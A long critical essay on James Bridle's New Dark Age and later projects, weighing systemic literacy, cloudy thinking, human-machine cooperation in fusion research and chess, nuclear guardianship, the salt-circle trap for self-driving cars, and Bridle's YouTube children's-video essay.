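# James Bridle's proposals for living with opaque computer systems: systemic literacy and agency

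## What systemic literacy means in New Dark Age (2018)

James Bridle (born 1980) is a British artist and writer who works on the cultural effects of technology and uses they/them pronouns. They took a master's in computer science and cognitive science at University College London, and wrote their 2004 dissertation on creative uses of artificial intelligence. Verso published their first book, *New Dark Age: Technology and the End of the Future*, in 2018. The book is about opacity. A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot see or follow how it works, because it is too complex, its owners keep it secret, or it is far away.

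Bridle proposes several ways of living with opaque computer systems. The first is systemic literacy, which means knowing how a system works, along with its history, purposes, consequences and links to other systems, and being able to criticise it. Another is "cloudy thinking", in which people admit what they cannot know and use that admission in their reasoning.

### More information, less power to act

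In *New Dark Age*, Bridle (2018) starts from the belief, which they trace to the Enlightenment, that more information leads to better decisions. If so, people should agree more now that anyone with an internet connection can reach vast stores of fact. Bridle instead sees conspiracy theories, fundamentalism and politics in which facts no longer matter. The title comes from a 1926 passage by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who imagined people fleeing from too much knowledge into the safety of a dark age.

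Chapter 7 ends with the case of James O'Reilly, who in May 2016 was driving away from a wildfire that had forced 88,000 people out of Fort McMurray, Canada, when his home security system sent an alert to his phone. It then streamed live video of his living room as the fire broke the window and smoke filled the frame. The cameras worked as advertised, but O'Reilly could do nothing. Bridle generalises from this that people know more and more about the world but are "less and less able to do anything about it". One case cannot support so broad a claim, and O'Reilly would have been no better off without the camera. Still, the example does show that seeing is different from controlling, although a vendor of security systems sells the two as one.

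Bridle also asks who gains from opacity, and in chapter 2 reads the history of computing as one of "ever-increasing opacity allied to a concentration of power". The operators of ENIAC, a computer that the US Army dedicated in 1946, could tell which phase of a weather calculation it had reached from a three-note jig in the noise of the card shuffler. In 1948 IBM put a rival machine behind plate glass in a former shoe shop in Manhattan, where anybody could watch it. For several months it ran simulations of the first hydrogen bomb day and night, without the people watching from the pavement knowing.

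The examples in chapter 5 are commercial. Amazon shelves its goods by need and association, so books end up next to saucepans, and workers cannot find anything without a handheld device that also times them. Uber used a program called Greyball to refuse rides to officials who were investigating the company. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and reduced emissions until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that on the road the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at forty times the legal limit.

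Bridle treats all three as examples of opacity used as a weapon, but they differ in ways that affect any remedy. Volkswagen hid a fact, and a regulator found it. The Amazon shelves are visible to everyone who works there, but they are arranged for a computer, and no disclosure would make the arrangement understandable to a person.

### What the cloud hides

The book's running example is the cloud. From the 1950s, electrical engineers drew a fuzzy circle, and later a cloud, for whatever lay outside the system they were working on, such as a power supply, a data exchange or another network. The symbol meant that readers of the diagram didn't need to look inside. This convention was sensible because engineers can't think about everything at once when they design a system. But as networks grew, what the symbol represented became a resource in its own right, and companies adopted the word "cloud"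 to sell it.

Bridle points out that the cloud consists of phone lines, optical fibre, satellites, undersea cables and warehouses full of computers that consume huge amounts of water and energy. All of this infrastructure has a physical location and falls under some country's laws. Google and Facebook like to build data centres in Ireland, where taxes are low, and in Scandinavia, where energy and cooling are cheap. People's emails, photographs, health records and credit ratings are stored on hardware that belongs to somebody else. Bridle adds that some of the vagueness about the cloud is deliberate, for reasons ranging from national security to wrongdoing. Shops, banks, libraries and voting also become harder for the public to inspect and regulate once they move into the cloud.

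The White Review's *James Bridle's 'New Dark Age'* goes further and asks whether an Occupy movement could form around data centres on the edges of cities. Protesters need a place that stands for the power they oppose, and an anonymous warehouse does that poorly. The review also repeats a forecast from the book's chapter on climate that blockchain software would use as much electricity as the entire United States by the end of 2019, but actual use was far lower. The error is a little awkward for Bridle, who criticises others for projecting the future from past data.

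Bridle has visited data centres and the places where the cloud's cables come ashore, and recommends that others do the same. They still call the resulting understanding "functional", because a person who has traced the cables knows better how the cloud works but may know no more about why it took this form or whom it serves.

### The parts of systemic literacy

In Chapter 1, Bridle distinguishes literacy from understanding: "What is required is not understanding, but literacy." Understanding here means a practical grasp of how something functions. Literacy includes that grasp and adds several other abilities.

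A literate person knows a system's context and consequences. Bridle turns this into questions anyone can ask about systems: where they came from, who designed them and what for, and which of those intentions "still lurk within them today". The book applies these questions to SABRE, the airline reservation network. SABRE descends from SAGE, a Cold War air defence system with a reputation for mistaking flocks of migrating birds for Soviet bombers, and it came about after the president of American Airlines met an IBM salesman on a flight. Bridle concludes too quickly from this history that there is a kernel of Cold War paranoia inside billions of journeys. A military ancestor does not show that anything military survives in a booking system, and the chapter offers no feature of SABRE that a passenger could point to.

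GPS is a better example of why a system's original purpose matters. The United States opened it to civilians after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and its signal now provides timing for power grids and stock markets as well as navigation for cars. Bridle notes that the US government can still deny the signal to any region it chooses. The system can therefore still serve its original military purpose, and a country that relies on it has a practical reason to know that.

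Systemic literacy also means refusing to treat any one system as a cure-all, because systems affect each other and a fix in one place moves the trouble elsewhere. Bridle describes how Japanese carmakers cut their stocks of parts by ordering small batches at short notice. Their suppliers then had to keep the parts waiting in trucks near the factory, and bore the cost.

Bridle's most difficult term is "metalanguage", the language a system uses to describe itself and interact with other systems. The easiest example is the cloud. Engineers use the symbol for a system whose inner workings they don't need to examine, while companies use the word to describe the whole infrastructure to the public. Someone fluent in the metalanguage knows what the word "cloud" leaves out and who benefits from the omission.

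Finally, literacy includes the ability to make and answer criticism. Bridle argues that these systems matter too much for only a few people to design and run them, especially when those few so easily align themselves with older elites. This part of the definition applies to the builders as well as the public, since somebody has to answer the criticism. Bridle does not specify in Chapter 1 who has to answer, or what should happen if they decline.

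Mari Bastashevski, who reviewed the book for Burlington Contemporary in January 2019, gives systemic literacy a stronger meaning than Bridle's own wording does. For Bastashevski it includes being able to alter a system's parameters in a way that changes the wider network. Her example is automated trading, where people may no longer understand how the system works but could still examine and change the conditions under which automated news moves the market. The book describes a relevant incident from April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. Trading programs that scan the news reacted before most people had read the message, and the Dow Jones index lost 150 points, or $136 billion in value, in under two minutes before recovering. A specialist in either news feeds or trading software could have missed the danger because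 it lay in the connection between them, which is a good argument for literacy that spans multiple systems. But changing such a connection takes more than understanding it. When a crash hit the Singapore Exchange later that year, the exchange itself had the power to limit orders, and did so.

### The plumbing analogy

Politicians and business leaders often respond to public ignorance of technology by calling for people to learn to code. Bridle calls this a good start, but compares it to learning plumbing. A person can learn to plumb a sink without learning about the water tables, political geography, ageing pipes and social policy that determine whether a town has clean water. Similarly, a programmer can write working code without knowing how the larger system affects people. Bridle has nothing against coding itself, and says in Huck's *How to resist the impending tech dystopia* that learning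 to code turns a computer from a kind of television into a hammer. They dislike the way coding is sold as training for a job.

Bridle then reverses the analogy, saying that nobody should have to be a plumber to use a toilet, or live in fear that the plumbing is trying to kill them. People are entitled to safe systems whether or not they understand them, and if the systems are unsafe, "no amount of education in just how bad they are will save us". Chapter 5 gives the example of a "smart" lock that opened by itself one night and let a stranger, who turned out to be a confused neighbour, into its owner's house. The owner reviewed gadgets and was presumably more literate than most, but he never learned why the lock had opened.

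In the first of the two directions, citizens need a wider education than coding classes give them, while in the second the duty falls on whoever builds and runs the systems. Bridle later combined the two in The Next Web, arguing that learning to code critically gives people agency and that the builders of social and life-support systems must commit to guiding their users. New Dark Age gives far more attention to the first. Yet people who know nothing about plumbing use it safely mostly because of building codes, licences and inspectors, so the plumbing analogy supports regulation at least as directly as it supports literacy.

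*New Dark Age* is not always easy for the nontechnical readers Bridle set out to reach. Bart Hawkins Kreps, in Resilience's *Beyond Computational Thinking* (2019), admires the book but found that its discussion of artificial intelligence assumes some familiarity with neural networks.

### Two meanings of computational thinking

Bridle wants systemic literacy to oppose a habit of mind they call "computational thinking". The term builds on solutionism, the belief that any problem can be solved with computation. In Bridle's account, computational thinkers have absorbed that belief so deeply that they can now describe the world only in computable terms, usually without noticing. Bridle picks as its founding statement a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about forecasting and controlling the weather: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

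Chapter 2 relies largely on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer over one's own observations, as evidence that ordinary people believe the world is computable. In a NASA flight simulator, crews received contradictory fire warnings while preparing for take-off. Of those who followed an automated system, 75 per cent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those who used a paper checklist. This is striking evidence of deference to machines under time pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pilots believed the world to be computable.

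The term "computational thinking" already had a respectable meaning in education. In *Computational Thinking*, a short article for computer scientists, Jeannette Wing (2006) proposed that every child should learn it alongside reading, writing and arithmetic. Wing meant the skills of breaking a large problem into parts, choosing a representation that makes it tractable, judging whether an approximate answer is good enough, and planning for the worst case. She described it as "conceptualizing, not programming" and as a way that humans think, adding that computers are dull. The idea spread, and in *Computational thinking, 10 years later*, Wing (2016) recalled saying in 2009 that she would not live to see computer science taught in schools, and was happy to have been wrong.

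Much of Bridle's criticism does not apply to Wing. She called the question of what is computable the most fundamental one and said that people know only parts of the answer, rather than claiming that everything is computable. She also rejected equating computing with coding twelve years before Bridle did. Her list of skills includes the confidence to use and change a large, complex system without understanding its every detail, which is close to something Bridle wants.

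Some of Bridle's complaint does apply to Wing, though. Wing hoped that computational thinking would become "so integral to human endeavors it disappears as an explicit philosophy", and Bridle worries about exactly this kind of thinking, which people use without noticing it. Wing also describes everyday acts in computing terms, so that a child packing a school bag is "prefetching and caching" and choosing a supermarket queue is performance modelling. These examples are harmless as teaching aids, but a pupil could master every skill on Wing's list without asking who owns a system or what its designers wanted from it. One of those skills is abstraction, or setting aside detail, which is what the engineers were doing when they drew the cloud. So Bridle's complaint is strongest as a description of what such a course leaves out, and a school could teach that too.

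### Literacy without power

In *James Bridle on why technology is creating a new dark age*, a July 2018 interview for The Verge, Adi Robertson raised the objection that people could become literate in these systems and still gain no real power over them. "Oh, absolutely," Bridle replied, adding that nothing guarantees power and that hoping for a guarantee is itself dangerous, but that literacy is one route to the possibility of some agency. Robertson then said that Bridle's examples of resistance looked individual and asked about climate change. Bridle spoke of stating the threat plainly and acting without waiting to win an argument over data, but did not explain how stating it plainly would lead to change on that scale.

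Knowledge of a system has sometimes shown people a way to act. Bridle told Huck that their favourite example is Rolling Jubilee, a campaign by American activists who learned that lenders sell bad debts to each other for pennies on the dollar. The activists raised money, bought debts and cancelled them. In London in 2016, UberEats couriers wanted to protest against a new contract but had no way to reach colleagues scattered across the city. They used the app to order pizzas to the site of the protest, and recruited each courier who delivered one. Uber gave way, though only briefly by Bridle's account. Besides this knowledge, the activists needed money and the couriers had to be willing to strike, and Uber still owned the app after the strike.

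That last point is central to a harsher version of the objection. The Intercept's 2018 review argued that the cables and data centres are capital, that their owners expect a return, and that power "can only be seized by action", never by thought alone. It said Bridle describes the infrastructure and the interests behind it very well but declines to ask whether the public should take it over. *Cloud Cuckoo Land*, a review in The Quietus, similarly noted that Bridle thinks complexity will always give power to a few people and says little about a positive alternative. Both reviews identify a real gap, whether or not public ownership is the answer.

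Bridle's concession to Robertson is consistent with the claim in chapter 1 that education cannot rescue people from unsafe systems. It is harder to reconcile with Bridle's statement in the same chapter that people are "powerless" within complex technologies unless they understand how these function and interconnect. The two are compatible only if people need literacy to take part in decisions about how systems develop, but don't need it to be safe and aren't guaranteed influence by having it. Bridle seems to accept this when they write that survival and solidarity "must be possible without understanding".

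Chapter 10 is harder to reconcile with the reply. At a private Google conference in 2013, Eric Schmidt, whom Bridle describes as the company's chief executive, said that the Rwandan genocide of 1994 would have been impossible if everyone had owned a smartphone, because the plans would have leaked and somebody would have reacted. Bridle counters that several governments had embassy staff in the country and that the US National Security Agency was recording the radio broadcasts that called for extermination. American satellites photographed roadblocks, mass graves and bodies in the streets of Butare, but the images became public only at a trial in 2012. Foreign powers had the information but lacked the will to use it. Bridle quotes an investigative report that blamed "political, moral, and imaginative weaknesses, not informational ones", and remarks that the line could serve as the punchline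 of the whole book.

This refutes Schmidt's argument, but it also raises a problem for literacy. If the best-informed institutions in the world did not act, a better-informed public might not either. Bridle can fairly reply that literacy is more than information, and that practice in thinking through consequences would at least help with the weakness of imagination. That reply does not address the political and moral weaknesses. The governments listening to the radio broadcasts in Rwanda knew what the broadcasts were doing, but did not stop them. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force there, later said that jamming the broadcasts and replacing them with messages of peace would have had a significant effect.

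## Acting under uncertainty and cooperating with machines: the book's other proposals

*New Dark Age* discusses the governments that watched the Rwandan genocide and did not act, although they knew enough to do so. It also deals with situations in which people have to act without knowing enough. Bridle's proposals for these situations are cloudy thinking, cooperation with machines, and guardianship, an idea from anti-nuclear activism.

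### Cloudy thinking

In Chapter 1, Bridle criticises the cloud as a metaphor that hides cables and warehouses, then tries to put the image to better use. Cloudy thinking, Bridle writes, "acknowledges an unknowing and makes of it productive rain". The image comes from *The Cloud of Unknowing*, a work of Christian mysticism by an anonymous fourteenth-century author, who described a cloud between people and God that thought cannot pierce. The author says people get through it by letting go of thought and attending to the present, and advises them to "Go after experience rather than knowledge".

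Bridle keeps two parts of this: some things will stay beyond understanding however much data people collect, and people can act only in the present, not in a future that somebody has computed for them. The chapter also quotes Virginia Woolf on the value of an unknown future. In January 1915 she wrote in her journal that the future was dark, which was the best thing it could be.

The medieval source fits computers imperfectly, because its author thought God was beyond human thought in principle, whereas people built the computer systems. Much of these systems' opacity comes from owners who keep secrets. Accepting the limits of knowledge makes sense for the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost some 600 points in five minutes and investigators argued about the cause for years. Bridle does not always distinguish such events from cases like Volkswagen's emissions software, where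 that acceptance makes no sense because the makers understood the software perfectly well.

Cloudy thinkers can still use computers, as long as they give the output no special authority. Bridle calls computers "tools for asking questions", and Chapter 5 ends by applying this idea to their failures. If a database has no row that fits somebody's identity, or an algorithm never settles on an answer, the failure is evidence that the world is more complicated than the machine's model. Bridle writes that complexity "is not a condition to be tamed, but a lesson to be learned."

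In an example from Chapter 6, Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, bought a Nikon camera in 2009 that kept failing to photograph her family and displayed the message "Did someone blink?" The software waited until everyone's eyes were open, but its definition of an open eye did not cover theirs. A cloudy thinker will ask whose faces the engineers tested it on, and what else they tested on the same faces, rather than trust the machine and ask the family to open their eyes wider.

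A failure doesn't always reveal its cause, though. In a story that Bridle calls probably apocryphal, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It sorted the test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the field. Investigators had to re-examine the photographs to discover that all those with tanks were taken in sunshine and all those of the empty forest under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Somebody with the power to fix the fault also has to care about it. From the 1950s Kodak calibrated its film with test cards showing a white woman and the word "Normal". By Bridle's account, the company dealt with the film's poor rendering of dark skin only after makers of chocolate and furniture complained that their products were hard to photograph.

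Chapter 9 gives the fullest demonstration of cloudy thinking. Bridle had published research on a flood of violent YouTube videos aimed at small children, many featuring familiar cartoon characters. Strangers wrote in claiming to have found the source, which they variously identified as a gang of paedophiles, a particular company, a rogue AI, or a state plot to corrupt Western youth. Bridle found most of these theories convincing for some of the videos but none convincing for all of them, and declined to choose. Bridle still wrote that showing such videos to children is abuse, and that the platform's owners have "an absolute responsibility" to deal with it, whoever made the videos.

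This is more useful than the talk of clouds and rain, because it separates the questions people must answer before they act from the ones that can wait. A prosecutor needs to know who made the videos before acting, but parents and YouTube do not. Bridle is less helpful on what YouTube should do, and says that how to respond without shutting down the service "has no easy answer".

### A fusion experiment with a human judge

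Chapter 4 introduces cooperation as an alternative to automated search. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, even though robots now test thousands of chemical combinations almost at once. Bridle thinks the robots have made the decline worse. He also lists rival explanations, such as stricter safety rules and existing drugs that are hard to improve on, and does not rule them out. The chapter's main positive example comes from nuclear fusion.

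Tri Alpha Energy, a company in California, was trying to keep a plasma, or superheated gas, stable long enough for atomic nuclei to fuse and release energy. Its C-2U machine had more than a thousand settings, many of which affected each other, and it could fire plasma only about once every eight minutes. Testing the settings one at a time was not feasible. An automatic search was risky because no single number measured how good a plasma was, and a bad combination of settings could wreck a unique machine. The company and machine-learning specialists from Google developed the Optometrist Algorithm, named after the eye test in which a patient says which of two lenses is clearer.

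The team first reduced the settings to fewer than 30 "meta-parameters", each of which changed a group of settings together. Every morning the operator repeated a few recent shots and picked the best as a reference. The program then changed many meta-parameters at once by taking a step from the reference in a random direction, usually a short step but occasionally a long one. The operator compared the new shot's measurements with those of the reference. If the new shot was better or about the same, it became the reference; otherwise the old one stayed. Accepting shots that were only about as good kept the search from getting stuck at settings that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The program also adjusted its step length so that the operator would accept roughly a third of the steps.

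The team used this method for 150 shots on seven days in September 2015. At first it tried to keep the plasma stable for longer. The operator then noticed that the plasma's total energy briefly rose in some shots, and began aiming for that instead. In the best shots, heating exceeded losses for a time. This was a first for the machine, though a long way from generating power. The team estimated that the overall rate of energy loss fell from about 1,250 per second to 1,000 or less, and that the part due to heat conduction by electrons halved. In its summary, the team reports a cut of more than 50 per cent in energy loss, which fits the estimate for electrons better than the overall one.

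The operator contributed by changing the goal halfway through, which the program could not do, and the program contributed by trying settings at the edges of the range, which people tend to avoid. But the team did not report a comparison with the program or the operators searching alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the partnership.

Bridle suggests that the lesson of such indescribably complex problems extends to "questions of morality and justice". That is a large step, because the operator could tell a good shot from a bad one within minutes, and everyone in the laboratory wanted roughly the same thing. The Quietus asks who should control these hybrids. The answer was easy at Tri Alpha, where the operators and the machine served the same company. It is harder in the Amazon warehouse of Chapter 5, where a worker and a handheld device also form a human-machine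 team, but the worker carries what the device chooses. Bridle asks for "mindful, thoughtful cooperation", but never requires that the human partner be able to refuse a proposal or change the goal.

### Advanced Chess and the record of human-machine teams

The other example of cooperation begins with the 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by the IBM computer Deep Blue. Some people responded by looking for ways to make games harder for computers. Chapter 6 describes Boris Alterman, an Israeli grandmaster who waited behind a wall of pawns so that the computer had more moves to calculate. In 2002 the engineer Omar Syed invented Arimaa, a game with rules simple enough for his four-year-old son but so many possible moves that programs would have difficulty playing it. Humans won the annual challenge until 2015, when a program beat them decisively.

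Kasparov chose to work with the machines. In Advanced Chess, a human and a program play as a team. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). The program checks every move the human is considering, which removes blunders and leaves the human free to plan. Writing in 2018, Bridle makes the stronger claim that a skilled player with a computer can defeat even the most powerful program, including one running on a better machine.

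There had been good evidence for this. Davies (2015), in *Cyborg Chess*, recalls that Arno Nickel used an ordinary PC to beat the supercomputer Hydra in a correspondence match, though Davies's own attempts at this kind of chess went less well. "Freestyle" tournaments, which allowed players any computer help, tested the idea on a larger scale. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports eight events in the largest series, between 2005 and 2008. Kasparov concluded from the 2005 results that a weak player with a good method of working with a machine could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a poor method.

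Human-led teams were still winning in 2014. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that the Englishman Anson Williams and his helpers finished first that April after two months of play. Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) describes a field of 30 that included specialists in pure computer chess as well as freestyle and correspondence players. This is weaker evidence than a match against a program playing entirely by itself, but it suggests that people could still add something.

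By the time Bridle's book appeared, human-machine teams probably could not beat the best chess programs playing alone. *AI in Chess* (2026), an online compilation of research, dates the end of the teams' era to about 2014 and describes programs as dominant since then. The date is approximate and the evidence for it thin, but the reason for the change is clear, because the compilation puts the best program 820 rating points above the best human. Under the chess rating formula, a gap that size means the human should score less than one point in a hundred games. A human partner can contribute to such a program's play only by overruling it, which will usually make its move worse. Chapter 6 cites no game or tournament for its claim, and its nearest note is to a BBC article from December 2015. Bridle calls every strategy other than cooperation "a retreat that cannot hold", yet human partners stopped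 being useful in chess at about the time that humans lost to computers at Arimaa.

Research outside chess supports this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23), but statistically significant. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI systems they used were far weaker than today's.

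The findings about when combinations of people and AI succeed may hold for longer than the average result. MIT Sloan, Malone's business school, reports that combinations did better in creating content and in tasks where people already outperformed the AI. The second condition would explain both of Bridle's examples. The fusion operators had something to add because they could judge a plasma when the program had no measure of quality. Chess players had something to add until programs surpassed them at choosing moves, and people could stop having something to add in any task where the program's judgement overtakes theirs.

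The best recent evidence for Bridle's case for cooperation is a 2025 study of medical diagnosis. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, and that groups combining several people with several AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind. People and machines made systematically different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. This is a sounder argument for cooperation than Bridle's, because people don't have to be better than the machine as long as they make different mistakes. However, it depends on that difference lasting as the models improve, and written cases are easier to study than patients.

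### Whether cooperation gives insight

Bridle also suggests, more cautiously, that playing alongside a machine "might" show people more about how it makes decisions than analysing its moves afterwards. If so, cooperation would be worthwhile even when the team loses, because it would make the machine less opaque.

The fusion operators learned about the plasma from the program, which showed them combinations they would not have tried, and they became better at guessing what would improve a shot. The program's choices were not mysterious, because they were random steps under rules the team had written. The team also did not need to know the physics behind the improved plasma to find it.

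Chess is a fairer test, and Bridle's account of the Go program AlphaGo is discouraging. People can see the moves it made against the champion Lee Sedol, but not how it chose them. A human partner would see the same moves sooner, could try alternatives and watch how the program responded, and would learn over time when to rely on it. That knowledge is valuable, and probably a large part of what good freestyle players had, but someone can have it without knowing how the program chooses its moves.

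The results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected are also indirect evidence against the claim. If people understood when an AI was right, they would accept its good answers and correct its bad ones, and their teams would regularly outperform both the person and the AI working alone, but on average the teams did not. Someone who works with one system for years may learn more than a participant in an experiment, and Bridle's "might" allows for that. Still, in Chapter 6 Bridle separately demands that machines explain themselves to people, which would hardly be necessary if working with them were enough to understand them.

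### Guardianship

Chapter 6 ends by extending cooperation to other nonhuman things as a form of stewardship, and Chapter 10 makes that idea more specific. It starts from the business slogan that data is the new oil. Bridle thinks nuclear power is a better comparison, because oil runs out, while people can exploit information indefinitely and the damage outlasts them.

Guardianship is an approach to dangerous things that already exist. Its supporters want radioactive waste kept where people can watch it, repair the containers and use better methods if somebody invents them. They reject the approach taken in Finland, which has dug a repository called Onkalo deep into its bedrock for spent nuclear fuel. By Bridle's account, the plan is to erase the site from the map afterwards and let people forget it.

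Bridle takes the idea from the Nuclear Guardianship Ethic, a statement written around 1990 and revised in 2011. Naropa University's *Nuclear Guardianship* traces it to the work of the eco-philosopher Joanna Macy and applies it to Rocky Flats, a closed nuclear weapons plant near Boulder, Colorado. According to the statement, later generations have a right to know about the waste and to protect themselves from it, so the present generation has to pass on what it knows about radiation and how to monitor and contain it. Deep burial would prevent that, according to the statement, and could spread contamination unnoticed.

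Bridle condenses this into taking responsibility for what people have already made, doing the least harm now, and not presuming to know or control future generations. This version omits some of the firmest demands. According to the original, production of radioactive materials "must cease", and the public should take full part in decisions, with access to "complete and comprehensible information". Bridle says only that guardianship "calls for change". The original also fits poorly with cloudy thinking, since a guardian has to measure radiation accurately, keep records and teach other people to read them. Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a group devoted to the site, accordingly advocates the most advanced monitoring available.

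There is a serious case for burying the waste. A guarded store is safe only while a society can afford the guards and remembers why it needs them, and the waste will be dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. Burial relies on rock instead. Both plans therefore depend on assumptions about the future, and guardianship assumes more than Bridle suggests. The advantage of guardianship is that people can still see and reach the waste, so they can correct mistakes.

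This approach suits some information problems better than others. A company can delete personal data, which is better than guarding them and is impossible with plutonium. Guardianship fits better when leaked copies can't be recovered, or when a city depends on a flawed system that it can't simply switch off. Somebody then has to keep watching the data or system, warn the people it could hurt, and pay for repairs. Bridle doesn't say who. The nuclear statement uses "we", which is easier to accept for a weapons plant built in a nation's name than for a private company's database.

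### Who gains from confusion

openDemocracy's *Welcome to the ‘New Dark Age.’* sums up the book as a call to embrace uncertainty. Even sympathetic readers saw difficulties in this. In Burlington Contemporary, Mari Bastashevski called thinking through uncertainty with machines "easier said than done", and observed that experienced scholars of technology still talk of deleting Facebook as if there were somewhere outside the network to go. The Quietus wanted to know how human-machine hybrids could be applied to the many problems the book describes.

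A more serious objection arises from Bridle's own evidence. Some people produce uncertainty on purpose, and a public that had learned to live with not knowing would suit them well. Chapter 9 describes Russian "troll farms" whose staff found it hard to change anyone's mind online and settled for confusing the debate. During the 2016 US election they posted in support of both Clinton and Trump. A Russian activist explained that the aim was to make political discussion "so stinky that normal people won't want to touch it". Chapter 7 traces the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" to a CIA lawyer who needed to answer a journalist's question about a secret ship without revealing anything. Police forces, ministers and publicists have since taken up the phrase.

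In Chapter 9, Bridle concedes that confusion serves "Kremlin spooks and child abusers alike", but replies that it is wider than any one group's interests because "it is how the world actually is". A better reply, also in the book, is that conspiracy theorists and fundamentalists offer simple stories to people who cannot bear to be without one. People who can leave a question open are less likely to accept those stories. This works against those who offer false certainty, but does little against a troll farm, whose purpose is to make people give up on finding out what is true.

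Bridle weakens the reply further by exaggerating how much is unknowable. He concludes in Chapter 9 that it is "impossible to tell who is doing what" online, a few pages after reporting that investigators had tied 419 Twitter accounts to one Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency. The investigators had learned a good deal, even though they had not found everyone, and giving up earlier would have helped only the agency.

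In practice Bridle is much less accepting of uncertainty than the slogan implies. After the 2012 London Olympics they asked the Metropolitan Police whether it had flown drones over the city, and the police would neither confirm nor deny that it held any information. Bridle reworded the question several times and took the case to the Information Commissioner, but never got an answer. They also asked the Civil Aviation Authority whether the police had applied for a licence to fly drones, and the authority readily told them that the police had not.

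## From experiments to community projects: how Bridle's idea of agency developed, 2017 to 2026

Bridle's enquiries about police drones depended on officials choosing to answer them. Bridle wanted such enquiries to provide agency, by which they mean the capacity to act meaningfully in the world, even without fully understanding it. In 2017 Bridle looked for agency by working alone on software for a self-driving car. By 2026 they were looking for it with other people on a Greek island, through projects involving solar power and seagrass.

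### The self-driving car and the salt circle

Bridle fitted an ordinary car with cameras and sensors and drove it around Greece for days. They used the recordings to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to match speed and steering angle to road conditions. In We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*, Bridle says the software could keep to its lane and react to other vehicles, but that they "certainly would not put my life in its hands."

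Bridle's software never drove the car, and Bridle told an interviewer that the car was not autonomous. A year later, in the TED talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, Bridle said "I built my own self-driving car", which is a much bigger claim. The difference matters because the project was partly about access. In VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, Bridle explains that they worked alone to show that they could, and that in theory, with a great deal of privilege and luck, anyone can. But they showed only that someone with a master's degree in computer science can learn how such a system works in principle. In *What It's Like to Really Know* (Spradlin, 2018), Bridle called machine learning "fiendishly complicated" and said that serious work needs data and computing power on the scale of Amazon or Google.

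Because Bridle built the software rather than only reading about it, they could train it to take every turning it came to, so that it would get lost. As they told Madsen (2017), in *James Bridle*, "When you build yourself, you can build in other possibilities." No manufacturer would sell a car like that, and anyone who has made one is unlikely to forget that somebody also chose the usual goal of reaching a destination efficiently.

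*Autonomous Trap 001* came out of the same research. Bridle (2017) describes laying a circle of salt around the car on Mount Parnassus on 14 March 2017, with a broken white line on the outside and a solid one on the inside. The rules of the road allow a vehicle to cross the broken line to enter but not the solid line to leave. Bridle described the trap to VICE as resistance and the software as understanding, and saw no reason why cab drivers shouldn't chalk such lines on side streets to stop the self-driving Ubers that were taking their jobs.

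Both activities require some knowledge of what the machine detects, though not the same amount. Bridle had to study machine vision to design the trap, but a cab driver would need only chalk to copy it. This supports Bridle's view that people can act without full understanding, provided that someone has studied the system and shared the result. However, Bridle had no autonomous car to test the trap on, and admitted to We Make Money Not Art that nobody outside the companies knew whether commercial cars learned this rule. Bridle also pointed out that engineers could use the trap to train cars to recognise such tricks, so publishing it might help the companies as much as the cab drivers.

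Bridle thought the best version of autonomous vehicles would be good public transport. They objected to private companies controlling the technology and putting people out of work, not to the technology itself. The trap addresses that objection only symbolically, because stopping a car does not stop the company from operating.

### The YouTube essay and what followed

On 6 November 2017 Bridle published "Something is wrong on the internet" on Medium, a blogging site. The essay described hugely popular channels of toy unboxings, nursery rhymes and re-edited cartoons, all seemingly aimed at very young children, and some of them frightening (Buckingham 2018, *The Trouble with Peppa Pig*). Chapter 9 of *New Dark Age* expands the essay.

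Bridle (2021) explains in *The Great Distractor* how the videos come about. YouTube's software recommends most of what people watch on the site. When a video does well, other makers copy it and fill their titles with the same search terms, because they aim to be recommended more than to please children. Even respectable makers follow this pattern. Bounce Patrol, a group of wholesome entertainers with 16.4 million subscribers, has posted "Alphabet Halloween", "Alphabet Superheroes" and "Alphabet Transport". Low-budget animators and automated programs produce further variations, trolls and parodists add violent ones, and the software mixes them all together.

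YouTube acted within days of the essay, but Bridle can take only part of the credit. The New York Times had reported on the videos on 4 November, and parents had been complaining since 2016. SiliconANGLE's *Google takes steps to crack down on vulgar YouTube videos* (2017) and Tubefilter's *YouTube Vows To Crack Down On Inappropriate Videos Aimed At Children* both mention the newspaper and Bridle in reporting the new policy, which restricted the offending videos to adults. YouTube denied that either had prompted the policy. MediaPost's *YouTube Developing New Policy To Shield Kids From Inappropriate Content* (2017) quotes The Verge's report that the company had been working on it for a while.

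YouTube had already acted against such videos, although it also had an obvious reason to say so. In *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, posted on 22 November, Wright, a vice-president at the company, dates its ban on advertising beside them to June. Business Insider's *Under fire for pointing kids to disturbing videos* dates the ban to August, still well before the essay. Wright says YouTube had removed advertisements from 3 million videos under the June rule, and from another 500,000 after tightening it.

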